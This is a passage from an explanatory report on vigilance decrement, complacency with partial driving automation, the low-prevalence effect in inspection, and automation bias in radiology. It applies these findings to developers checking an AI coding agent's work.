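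Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so inattention then cannot explain the crashes. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered. Everyone who avoided the obstacle had begun steering at least a second before reaching it.

Drivers reported afterwards how far they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and nearly all of the 21 said they had expected the car to act. Drivers with high and low trust first looked surprised at about the same time, with medians of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the obstacle. But those with high trust steered only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. Trust seems to have had more effect on what drivers did about the obstacle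 than on when they noticed it.

A crash may change what people say about their trust, and the researchers treat the link between trust and crashing as an association rather than a cause. Late noticing may also have contributed to the crashes. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference fell short of the study's strict threshold for significance. One person judged when each driver showed surprise, based on facial expressions and movements, so some of the timings may be wrong.

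Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no apparent difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it, and the rule didn't make drivers steer earlier. Requiring a developer to open every changed file may help just as little if the developer sees an odd line but assumes the agent has dealt with it elsewhere.

### What reaction time leaves out

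Missed hazards can make average reaction times look better, because the average includes only drivers who respond. Suppose ten drivers meet the same hazard early in a drive. Six respond after 1.5 seconds, two after 3 seconds and two not at all, so the average is about 1.9 seconds. Later, the two slow drivers also miss a similar hazard, and the other six respond as quickly as before. The average falls to 1.5 seconds even though misses have doubled.

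Researchers can avoid this by also assigning a time to people who don't respond. When a driver never took an action, Pipkorn and colleagues recorded the time at which the car reached the obstacle. This works on a test track because there is a last moment to act. However, it gives similar times to a driver who steers just before the crash and one who never steers, even though the first has understood the danger and the second may not have.

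Reaction time measures only how late people notice a hazard. Experimenters must also count how many hazards people miss and how often they notice one but don't act on it.

| Failure | Example from the experiments | Measure that captures it | When checking the refund code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Missing a double step on Mackworth's dial | Share of hazards detected | Reading past the rule |
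| Noticing late | Slower responses late in a simulated drive | Reaction time | Finding the rule after refunds have gone out |
| Noticing without acting | Watching the obstacle and never steering | Share of noticed hazards that people act on | Seeing the rule and assuming it is intended |

The match is loose even in the middle row. A driver's reaction time starts when the hazard appears, but no such event alerts a developer to the refund rule. The developer could first read the rule three weeks late, then reject the code within a second.

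### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that experimenters partly create the vigilance decrement they measure. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In a typical vigilance experiment, someone else chooses the task, the display and the length of the watch. The observer can't rearrange the screen or do something more useful, and has little reason to care about the signals. On this view, the decrement reflects bad task design as much as human attention.

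Some of Mackworth's results fit this argument. A telephone call could restore performance, so the observers could still detect signals, and something about the situation had stopped them from doing so. The people who watched only the gauges in Parasuraman's simulator also show that poor detection is not inevitable in a laboratory.

Before Mackworth built his dial, however, the air force already suspected that attention fades, so the problem was not confined to laboratories. This doesn't show that the cause lay in the observers, because military radar work was also an imposed task with a poor display. Greenlee and colleagues also found a decline when they replaced the abstract dial with a road scene. But their participants were in a simulator, where a missed hazard could not hurt them, and the experimenters had still assigned the task.

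Laboratory experiments may understate how many rare problems people miss, even if they exaggerate how fast detection falls during a session. Participants know they are being tested, and experimenters include enough signals to measure detection. A driver on an ordinary motorway, or a developer with a normally reliable agent, may go much longer without encountering a problem.

Hancock's objection is perhaps more useful as a guide to when the decrement will appear than as a reason to dismiss it. Many real jobs, such as supervising an automated car, require people to watch something dull that they can't control. If the imposed pace and display cause the decrement, a developer's vigilance should decline less when he reviews at his own pace, as Parasuraman's account of event rate and memory load also implies. But that would not help someone whose employer requires him to approve a long queue of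 agent changes before he goes home.

### Hazards that appear and soon reveal themselves

In all these experiments, the problem arises while the participant is there to see it and ends soon afterwards. Mackworth's pointer returns to single steps, the computer resets the gauge after ten seconds, and the car reaches the obstacle. The experimenter also knows when each hazard occurs, so responses are easy to score, but nobody has to search for an error made an hour earlier.

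A miss in these experiments is also final. Someone who overlooks a faulty gauge can't find the fault at the end of the session, but a developer who overlooks the refund rule on Monday could still find it on Tuesday, before any refunds go out. The hit rates therefore can't be used to estimate p for finished work. The experiments also can't show how long errors go unnoticed across several checks, or how often people find them within the recovery window.

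Participants in the gauge experiment got immediate feedback when they caught a fault but none when they missed one, because the computer corrected the fault without alerting them. People who accept an agent's faulty work are in a similar position. But a missed fault in the experiment did no damage, while the refund rule keeps producing wrong payments.

Another experiment in the 1992 report is a little closer to checking delegated work. Parasuraman and colleagues let software take over one of three tasks in ten-minute blocks and made it perform badly now and then, for instance by letting the tracking target drift. Participants had to note these lapses and report them after the block. The researchers did not ask for a report after every block, to discourage people from hunting for lapses. Participants reported 50 per cent of the lapses in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring the gauges, and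 25 per cent in managing fuel.

Only six people supervised each automated task, so the percentages are rough. The participants also had to report from memory what they had seen, whereas a developer who was in a meeting when the agent wrote the refund rule can still read it in the file.

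## Observation of drivers using assistance on public roads

Researchers who study how people supervise a car on public roads can't plan the hazards as they would in a laboratory. They have to record ordinary driving for weeks or months and look for hazards afterwards.

### How a naturalistic driving study works

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors, and people drive as they normally would, with no experimenter in the car. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed two sets of recordings from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Nearly all the cars had both adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and some form of lane keeping. Five cameras filmed the road, the rear view and the driver's face, hands and feet. A sixth filmed the instrument panel, and software read its icons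 to identify which assistance was switched on. Sensors recorded speed, acceleration, braking, lane position and location.

Nobody can watch thousands of hours of video closely, so the researchers take two kinds of sample. To find dangerous moments, they search the sensor data for triggers such as hard braking, swerving or an imminent collision, and trained staff watch the video to confirm that something happened. They also take short clips of ordinary driving as a baseline. If half of the drivers in dangerous moments were holding a phone, the researchers would need to know how many hold one in ordinary driving to judge whether phone use is linked to danger.

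For the thirty drivers who used their own cars, Dunn and colleagues paired each ten-second clip of driving with assistance on with a clip of the same driver when assistance was available but off. The paired clips also matched in time of day, speed, and whether it was a weekday or weekend.

### Near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes

The 30 owners drove 359,155 miles in total, each over about a year, and had four crashes, some possibly very minor. If crashes happen independently, a count of four is compatible with a true average of about 1 to 10, which is far too imprecise for comparing driving with and without assistance. The owners also had 155 near-crashes, in which an evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash. For the 159 events together, the compatible range is about 135 to 186.

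Using near-crashes in this way assumes that they have much the same causes as crashes and differ mainly in how they end. This may not hold, because a near-crash by definition includes a manoeuvre that worked. In the test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues, about half of the drivers who hit the obstacle never steered. On a public road, such drivers would add to the few crashes, not to the many near-crashes. A sample made up mostly of near-crashes may therefore include too few drivers who saw a danger and left the car to deal with it.

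Dunn and colleagues found no significant difference in the owners' rate of crashes and near-crashes between driving with assistance on and driving with it off. Only 45 of the events happened with assistance on, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Drivers also chose when to switch assistance on, mostly on motorway-type roads, so the comparison is partly between kinds of road.

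### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

In its Advanced Vehicle Technology study, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lends production cars to volunteers for a month. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, have used the study's recordings to see how drivers change as they gain experience.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and following distance and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver must supervise it and hold the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were operating electronics or had both hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports little or no difference in disengagement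 at first between driving with and without the system. After a month of using it, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues applied the same approach to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A is the ten drivers from the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent. Volvo improved the lane centring before group B drove the cars, and strengthened the warnings to hold the wheel before group C drove them. The table gives the percentage of time on motorway-type roads that drivers spent on visual-manual activities, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

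| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| Group C | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B did less besides driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they didn't, but in the second fortnight they did more. Drivers in group C spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other activities from the beginning.

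Manual driving is a useful control. Group A also became more distracted when driving manually, so some of its change may come from getting used to the car or the cameras. Familiarity can't explain the change in group B, whose distraction fell in manual driving and rose with Pilot Assist.

However, Group B's increase is based on very little driving. Its ten members used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total during the second fortnight, and a quarter of that is nine minutes. Their episodes of eating, grooming and similar tasks averaged 22 seconds with a standard deviation of 59 seconds, so a few long episodes must account for much of the time.

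The researchers express the change as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 7.4 per cent is odds of 0.08 and 24.7 per cent is odds of 0.33, about four times as high. In their statistical model, the ratio is 4.4 for group B, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.8. For group A it is 3.3, with an interval from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes 1, the value for no change. The evidence in group A is firmer for taking both hands off the wheel, which rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of Pilot Assist time.

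Group C used different software from the other groups, but the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training now emphasised the system's benefits. Any of these differences might explain why the group's members relaxed so early.

### Owners and borrowers

Dunn and colleagues compared the 30 owners, who already knew and trusted their systems, with 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks and mostly had little or no experience of such systems. Owners were doing something besides driving in 58 per cent of clips when speed and steering assistance were both on, compared with 47 per cent when the assistance was available but off. Their odds of doing a task that needed their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with both on. Borrowers did something besides driving less often with both systems on (60 per cent of clips) than with neither on (69 per cent).

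From this, Dunn and colleagues propose three phases of use. Drivers first test a system they don't fully trust, then learn where they can rely on it, and may become inattentive or drowsy once they are experienced. The idea is plausible, but it rests on comparing different people, who drove different cars and had different amounts of training. When the researchers left out five owners who had joined the study within three months of getting their cars, the owners' odds ratio rose only from 1.8 to about 2. Drowsiness also fits the phases poorly, because it was more common among the borrowers than among the owners.

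The Volvo trials suggest that the change can also come sooner, since groups A and B changed within four weeks. Dunn and colleagues assume that borrowers were still in the testing phase throughout their own four weeks. But the figures for borrowers pool all four weeks, so an early decrease in distraction could have hidden a later increase.

None of these studies randomized when assistance was on, and a driver may switch it on because he already plans to eat a sandwich. Dunn and colleagues also point out that if a driver is going to look away, it may be less risky with assistance on. More distraction therefore doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Distraction is even harder to interpret with AI agents, because a developer who goes to a meeting while the agent writes the refund code is using it as intended. Complacency would show in how he checks the code when he returns.

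Early results from MIT's study of Tesla drivers were more reassuring. Dunn and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Fridman and colleagues in which drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's equivalent of Pilot Assist, anticipated "tricky situations" or responded to them immediately. But by Dunn and colleagues' account, these situations ended with the driver taking over from Autopilot, so the sample can't show how many situations drivers failed to notice.

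Crash investigations have the opposite bias, because they leave out inattentive drivers who didn't crash. Reagan and colleagues cite reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board from 2017 and 2020, in which inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes involving partial automation, but caution that these crashes don't represent all cars that have it.

### Learning to satisfy the attention reminder

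Many cars remind drivers to pay attention, but a car can only infer attention from behaviour. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) used MIT recordings of 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for four weeks and had never used partial automation before. At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers through a sensor for turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the screen showed a small picture of hands on a wheel, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, a red picture and a tone followed within about 15 seconds. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

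The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders, all but 72 of which ended at the silent first stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. A car company counting only escalated reminders would conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

In the video, however, the share of time with both hands off the wheel in the seconds around first-stage reminders was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant.

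Reaction time would have shown little of this. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. The first-stage reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter, which on its own would look like an improvement.

The sample is small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues also coded behaviour only around the reminders, and could not tell where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage cases. The sensor measured attention poorly, both when it triggered reminders and when it ended them. In about half of the first-stage cases that could be coded, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and drivers sometimes stopped a reminder with a knee.

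In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that people trained to treat nudging the wheel as paying attention will nudge the wheel. Software that makes a developer tick "I have reviewed these changes" before deploying them would probably teach the developer to tick the box. Mueller and colleagues are more hopeful about reminders with consequences, because lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. But a lockout requires the system to detect neglect, and a tool that can't detect whether a developer understood the refund rule can't time a lockout well.

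### Weeks of use and minutes at the wheel

Complacency should build up over weeks of use, whereas a vigilance decrement should appear within a single drive. A simple model separates the two:

log odds of distraction = a + b × (weeks of use) + c × (minutes into this drive)

Here a is a driver's starting level, b is slow adaptation and c is decline within a drive. A driver with a large b and a c of zero would be as distracted in the first minute of a drive as in the last, but more distracted than he was a month earlier.

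Reagan and colleagues estimated something like b by comparing fortnights, and Mueller and colleagues did so by comparing weeks, but neither estimated c. The average trip in the Volvo data contributed only 13 minutes on motorway-type roads, whereas Mackworth found the steepest loss after half an hour. Dunn and colleagues took a single ten-second clip from each of the owners' trips, which can't show change within a trip. The road evidence therefore supports the idea that complacency builds up over weeks, while the evidence that detection falls during one automated drive still comes from simulators.

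Cameras also miss mind-wandering. A driver who faces the road while thinking about work counts as attentive, so both kinds of decline may be larger than the recordings show.

A team could estimate both slopes for people who check an agent's work. It would need a record of how many jobs each reviewer had already delegated and how many minutes into a review they opened each file.

### What carries over to delegated work

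Researchers who study delegation can borrow the driving studies' measures of exposure. In the Tesla trial, the number of first-stage reminders rose by 39 per cent, but the rate per mile rose by only 26 per cent because people drove further with Autopilot on. Similarly, a count of errors found in an agent's work means little without the number of jobs delegated and, preferably, their size.

Following the same person over time would also help in studying how people check agents' work. Groups A and C used the same model of car in the same city, yet in the first two weeks group C spent more than five times as much of its Pilot Assist time on other activities. Comparing newcomers from group C with experienced users from group A would have suggested that experience makes drivers more attentive. A team that wants to know whether its developers have become complacent should compare each developer's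 reviews of agents' code in March with the same developer's in January. It could also use reviews of colleagues' code as a control, as Reagan and colleagues used manual driving.

Event triggers such as hard braking don't carry over to agent logs. When the agent writes the refund rule at 10:12, the log records only an ordinary file edit. A program could search the logs for failed tests, crashes or changes that someone later reversed, but it would find only errors that had already become visible. To find the others, an observer has to inspect the work or wait for it to fail.

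For the same reason, near-crashes have no direct counterpart. The closest equivalent would be an error that a reviewer catches shortly before it does damage, such as the refund rule found at eleven o'clock, before the code goes live. A driver who fails to avoid a hazard usually leaves a record too, the crash itself, but a reviewer who misses an error leaves none. If an agent makes 20 errors for each of two teams, and one team catches 15 while the other catches 5, the first team has three times as many near misses on record because it checks better, whereas a higher rate of near-crashes is a warning.

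Waiting for failures distorts the record in another way, because recent errors have had less time to surface. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors every month, and a tenth of those still hidden surface each month. The team knows of 10 errors from a given month's work after one month and 72 after a year. If it compares last month's work with work from a year ago, the agent appears to have become about seven times as reliable, even though its error rate is the same.

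A team can avoid this problem by drawing accepted jobs at random and inspecting them again, much as Dunn and colleagues chose their baseline clips without waiting for anything to go wrong. Inspecting a job again takes more work than watching ten seconds of video, and the second inspector may overlook the same discounted orders as the first.

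## Studies of inspectors looking for hidden faults

A factory inspector examining a finished circuit board is in much the same position as the developer who returns to the refund code at eleven o'clock. Any fault is already there and stays there while the inspector looks for it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, in which observers look for brief signals, with medical screening, in which each image stays on the screen until the radiologist is ready for the next one.

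An inspector can miss a fault by never looking at the right spot, or by looking at it and failing to recognise the fault. Some experiments measure how much area people cover and how long they spend looking, as well as the share of faults they report.

Reviewers of delegated work probably do worse than this comparison suggests, because inspectors usually know what a fault looks like. Someone checking circuit boards has pictures of cracks, scratches and bad solder joints, but a developer reviewing an agent's code has no such guide to errors like a refund rule that ignores discounts.

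### Setting one's own pace

European rules let airport security officers inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) say the limit seems to come from vigilance research rather than from studies of X-ray inspection. They tested the limit at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two officers could inspect images for up to an hour and stop sooner if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to the usual routine. Together, the two groups inspected more than 436,000 images in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

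The airport's software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into some of the images, so the researchers could count how many the officers found. When officers in the group with longer sessions worked at a low or average rate, the share of threats they found did not fall significantly over the hour. It fell only when they had many images to inspect per minute, which was the case for about 15 per cent of images. Over the whole study, the two groups found 85.5 and 85.7 per cent of the inserted threats.

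Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez with a similar pattern. When officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30. When they inspected images more slowly, their hit rate stayed level. This fits Parasuraman's emphasis on the event rate.

The airport result may understate the decline because officers who felt tired could stop, so the data from the last minutes of the hour come mostly from officers who felt able to continue. This limitation matters less for delegated work, since a developer can usually stop too.

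*A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986) found that people who set their own pace did better overall than people whose viewing time was fixed by a machine. The difference disappeared when the machine gave them enough time, so the advantage seems to come from having enough time rather than from controlling it. People also did better when they searched for one type of flaw instead of three. This might be a reason to read an agent's code once for errors involving money and again for errors involving access, although code is very different from the material in the experiment.

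Results from industry are mixed. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, by Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, reviews several tests of eddy current inspection, which uses electric currents to find cracks in metal. In a four-hour field test, inspectors chose their own pace and breaks, and neither hits nor false alarms changed significantly between the first and second halves. In laboratory versions lasting 60 to 90 minutes, performance fell by 1 to 5 per cent. Inspectors checking chicken carcasses at a pace set by the processing line improved at first, then slowly got worse for more than an hour and ended below their starting level.

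Ghylin and colleagues also analysed results from 66 airport screeners who inspected simulated X-ray images without breaks for four hours, or until they had seen 1,000. Hits and false alarms both fell, while sensitivity stayed the same. By the second hour, the screeners were spending less time searching each image. The fall in hits and false alarms looks like a stricter criterion, but shorter searches could have the same effect, because someone who examines less of a bag finds fewer things to report, rightly or wrongly.

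People who set their own pace can also hurry. In the first of two experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. They had no time limit, but a frame around each set of four images turned pink after 36 seconds to suggest moving on. Average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last. Detection didn't fall significantly, but it was poor throughout, and people working alone found only about 40 per cent of the targets. In the second experiment, detection changed significantly over the session, and averages in the last quarter were slightly below those for the whole session.

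Self-paced inspectors therefore seem to decline less than Mackworth's observers, as the theories predict, especially if they can take breaks. But their hit rate can be low even when it is steady. In the airport study, differences between officers accounted for over five times as much of the variation in hit rate as time, workload, date and time of day combined. A team may gain more from finding out which reviewers miss the most than from limiting the length of its reviews.

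### The low-prevalence effect

Inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. They also decided much sooner that a display had no tool when tools were rare.

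Suppose people who review an agent's work had the same miss rates. If half of all jobs contained an error, 3.5 per cent of jobs would still contain one after review. If the agent improved until only one job in a hundred contained an error, that figure would fall to 0.3 per cent. The agent would make 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer would get past the reviewer.

The rarity of each kind of fault also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how easy they were to see. Even so, a developer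 who often finds errors in an agent's code may be poor at finding a kind that appears once a year.

Much of the effect looks like a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1 to 30 per cent of displays contained a target and one in which 40 to 60 per cent did. People's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

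The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications gave too little data.

Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which a stricter criterion can arise in two ways. A searcher may need more evidence before calling something a target, or may give up sooner. A developer who needs more evidence reads the rule in the refund code and lets it pass, while one who gives up sooner closes the code before reaching the rule.

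Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured mind-wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to it. The combined results can't rule this out, because lapses of attention can look like a stricter criterion.

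The shift was almost one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of saying so. In Song and Wolfe's experiment on road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback.

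Delegated work rarely comes with such feedback, so reviewers may be less prone to the effect than people in laboratories. But thirty jobs without a complaint could influence a developer much as thirty "correct" messages would. This is a guess that experiments on visual search don't test.

### Attempts to cure it

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. They included having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly, and adding more common targets to the search. The only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts with common targets and feedback between longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms.

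*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn, but some later attempts have had partial success. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports improvement from both measures. False feedback makes people believe they have missed more targets than they have. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

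A remedy that only changes the criterion reduces misses but adds false alarms. A false alarm in breast screening can mean further tests and weeks of worry for a healthy woman, while one in code review may mean ten minutes of rereading. A software team can therefore tolerate many more false alarms for each extra error found, at least while reviewers still take the alarms seriously.

Some misses come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can become biased towards that response, and so answer too quickly. People who can take back their last answer catch some of these mistakes. A short delay between approving an agent's work and deploying it might give a developer the same chance.

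### Boards that a robot had already checked

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied what happens when a machine inspects first. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone, and the others believed they were double-checking a robot arm that marked defects in red. The researchers had scripted the marks, and the robot inspected nothing. It appeared to find every defect in the first three blocks of 80 pictures, then missed five of the 24 defects in the fourth.

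People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85 per cent), and people working with the robot found 3.3 (66 per cent).

The researchers also measured how much of each picture people looked at and for how long. They blurred all but a small window, which people moved with the mouse, and the computer recorded what they uncovered. Both groups uncovered around 90 per cent of each picture. They spent about 19 seconds on each at first and 11 seconds later on. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, and both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

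Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. A manager who monitored only how long they spent or how much they uncovered would not have noticed a problem.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers made statistical comparisons of looking only for the first three blocks, but all the missed defects were in the fourth. The difference in detection also appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test. A two-sided test of the same statistic would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

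The low-prevalence effect could also explain the result. Before the fourth block, people working with the robot had seen 240 pictures without an unmarked defect, so the prevalence of faults they had to find themselves had been zero. People working alone had been finding defects throughout, which also gave them more practice. A developer whose agent runs its own tests is in a similar position to the people with the robot, because the tests remove the easy errors and leave few to find.

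Cymek's second experiment used a similar method, but the first inspector was supposedly a person. In the last quarter of the session, this partner left all nine targets unmarked. People checking the partner's work found 3.1 of them on average and people working alone found 3.2, a difference that was nowhere near significant. The checkers raised fewer false alarms than people working alone or people who inspected first. They also uncovered slightly more of the images in the last quarter, perhaps because they had noticed that the marks had stopped. People might become suspicious in the same way if an agent stopped reporting problems altogether, but they would have no such clue if it missed a single problem.

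Second inspectors may check less well when they have other tasks to do. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people had to check a reliable partner's quality ratings for chemicals while doing two other tasks. These second inspectors checked much less and found fewer defects. She also describes an experiment in which people proofread a document after someone else had. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

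A second check is still worth having. In Cymek's first experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks, and together they found about 71 per cent of the targets. If one inspector finds a share p and a second works independently and equally well, the two together should find

1 − (1 − p)²

With a p of 0.40, the formula predicts that two inspectors working independently will find 64 per cent of the faults. The pairs did at least as well as predicted, so working in a team did not make these people careless. A developer could get some of this independence by reading the refund code before the agent's summary of it.

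### Wrong advice on mammograms

The robot failed by omission, whereas the supposed AI in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, gave wrong answers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

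| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, but the table combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A radiologist who would have got 60 per cent right without help would have done better with the correct suggestions and worse with the wrong ones. The share of wrong suggestions, 30 per cent, was also high for a commercial product.

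*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings when the marks were not shown, but in only seven when they were. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

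Ratings show only what the readers decided. A radiologist who copied a wrong suggestion without studying the mammogram would give the same rating as one who studied it, saw the right answer and deferred to the AI. The second radiologist resembles the drivers who watched an obstacle and never steered. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could record eye movements, or ask for a rating both before and after showing the suggestion.

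The second method also works for delegated tasks. A reviewer could write down what the refund code should do with a discounted order before reading the agent's description of the code. If he then approves the wrong rule, the note will show whether he knew the right one.

### Planted threats in baggage

Officers hardly ever see a real bomb or gun, so airports can't learn much about detection from real cases. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a way of seeding faults. Software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon with the image of a real passenger's bag. After the officer decides whether the bag is safe, the software points out the fictional threat.

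In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) give three reasons for the practice. It makes threats less rare, gives officers feedback they would otherwise lack, and lets the airport calculate each officer's hit rate. Under European rules, many airports send officers with a low hit rate for extra training, and those officers have to pass a test before inspecting bags again.

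The measurement is the most useful part for anyone checking delegated work, because it estimates p. In the study by Buser and colleagues, officers with longer sessions saw an average of 287 planted threats each. An officer who finds 85 per cent of 287 has a true rate of roughly 81 to 89 per cent, if the planted threats are a fair sample. A developer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has an estimated p of 0.70, but the true value could easily be from 0.48 to 0.85. A small team would therefore do better to pool its reviewers' results than to rank them.

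The evidence that planting threats improves detection of real ones is much weaker. The 287 planted threats were spread over about 13,000 images, a prevalence of 2.2 per cent. Most laboratory studies of rare targets use 2 to 5 per cent, so planting at this rate still leaves threats rare. The successful bursts in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments provide some support for planting, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read the images. That result gives teams no reason to plant errors instead of adding a second reviewer.

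Planted threats may also look different from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images. The officers judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 per cent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8 per cent of those with the threat inside a bag. An officer who learns to spot such flaws could achieve a high hit rate without getting better at finding weapons. The researchers think the practice still serves its purpose because officers found two-thirds of the images realistic, but this conclusion is based on how the images look, not on a test with real threats.

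Seeded faults in code have a similar problem. A team can easily plant a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, but will find it much harder to plant an omission that none of its members has thought of. Suppose a reviewer finds 90 per cent of wrong signs and 30 per cent of omissions. If 80 per cent of the seeded faults are wrong signs and the rest are omissions, the reviewer will find 78 per cent of them. If the agent's real faults have the opposite mix, the reviewer will find only 42 per cent. Past faults that the team found late may make better seeds than invented ones, because reviewers have already missed them.

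Teams that plant errors also have to remove them afterward. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers reinspected every bag with a planted threat, because the fictional weapon might have distracted someone from a real one. A team that plants a wrong refund rule needs a reliable record of where it is, since a rule left in place could cause the damage that checking is meant to prevent.

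### Reviewing code written by people

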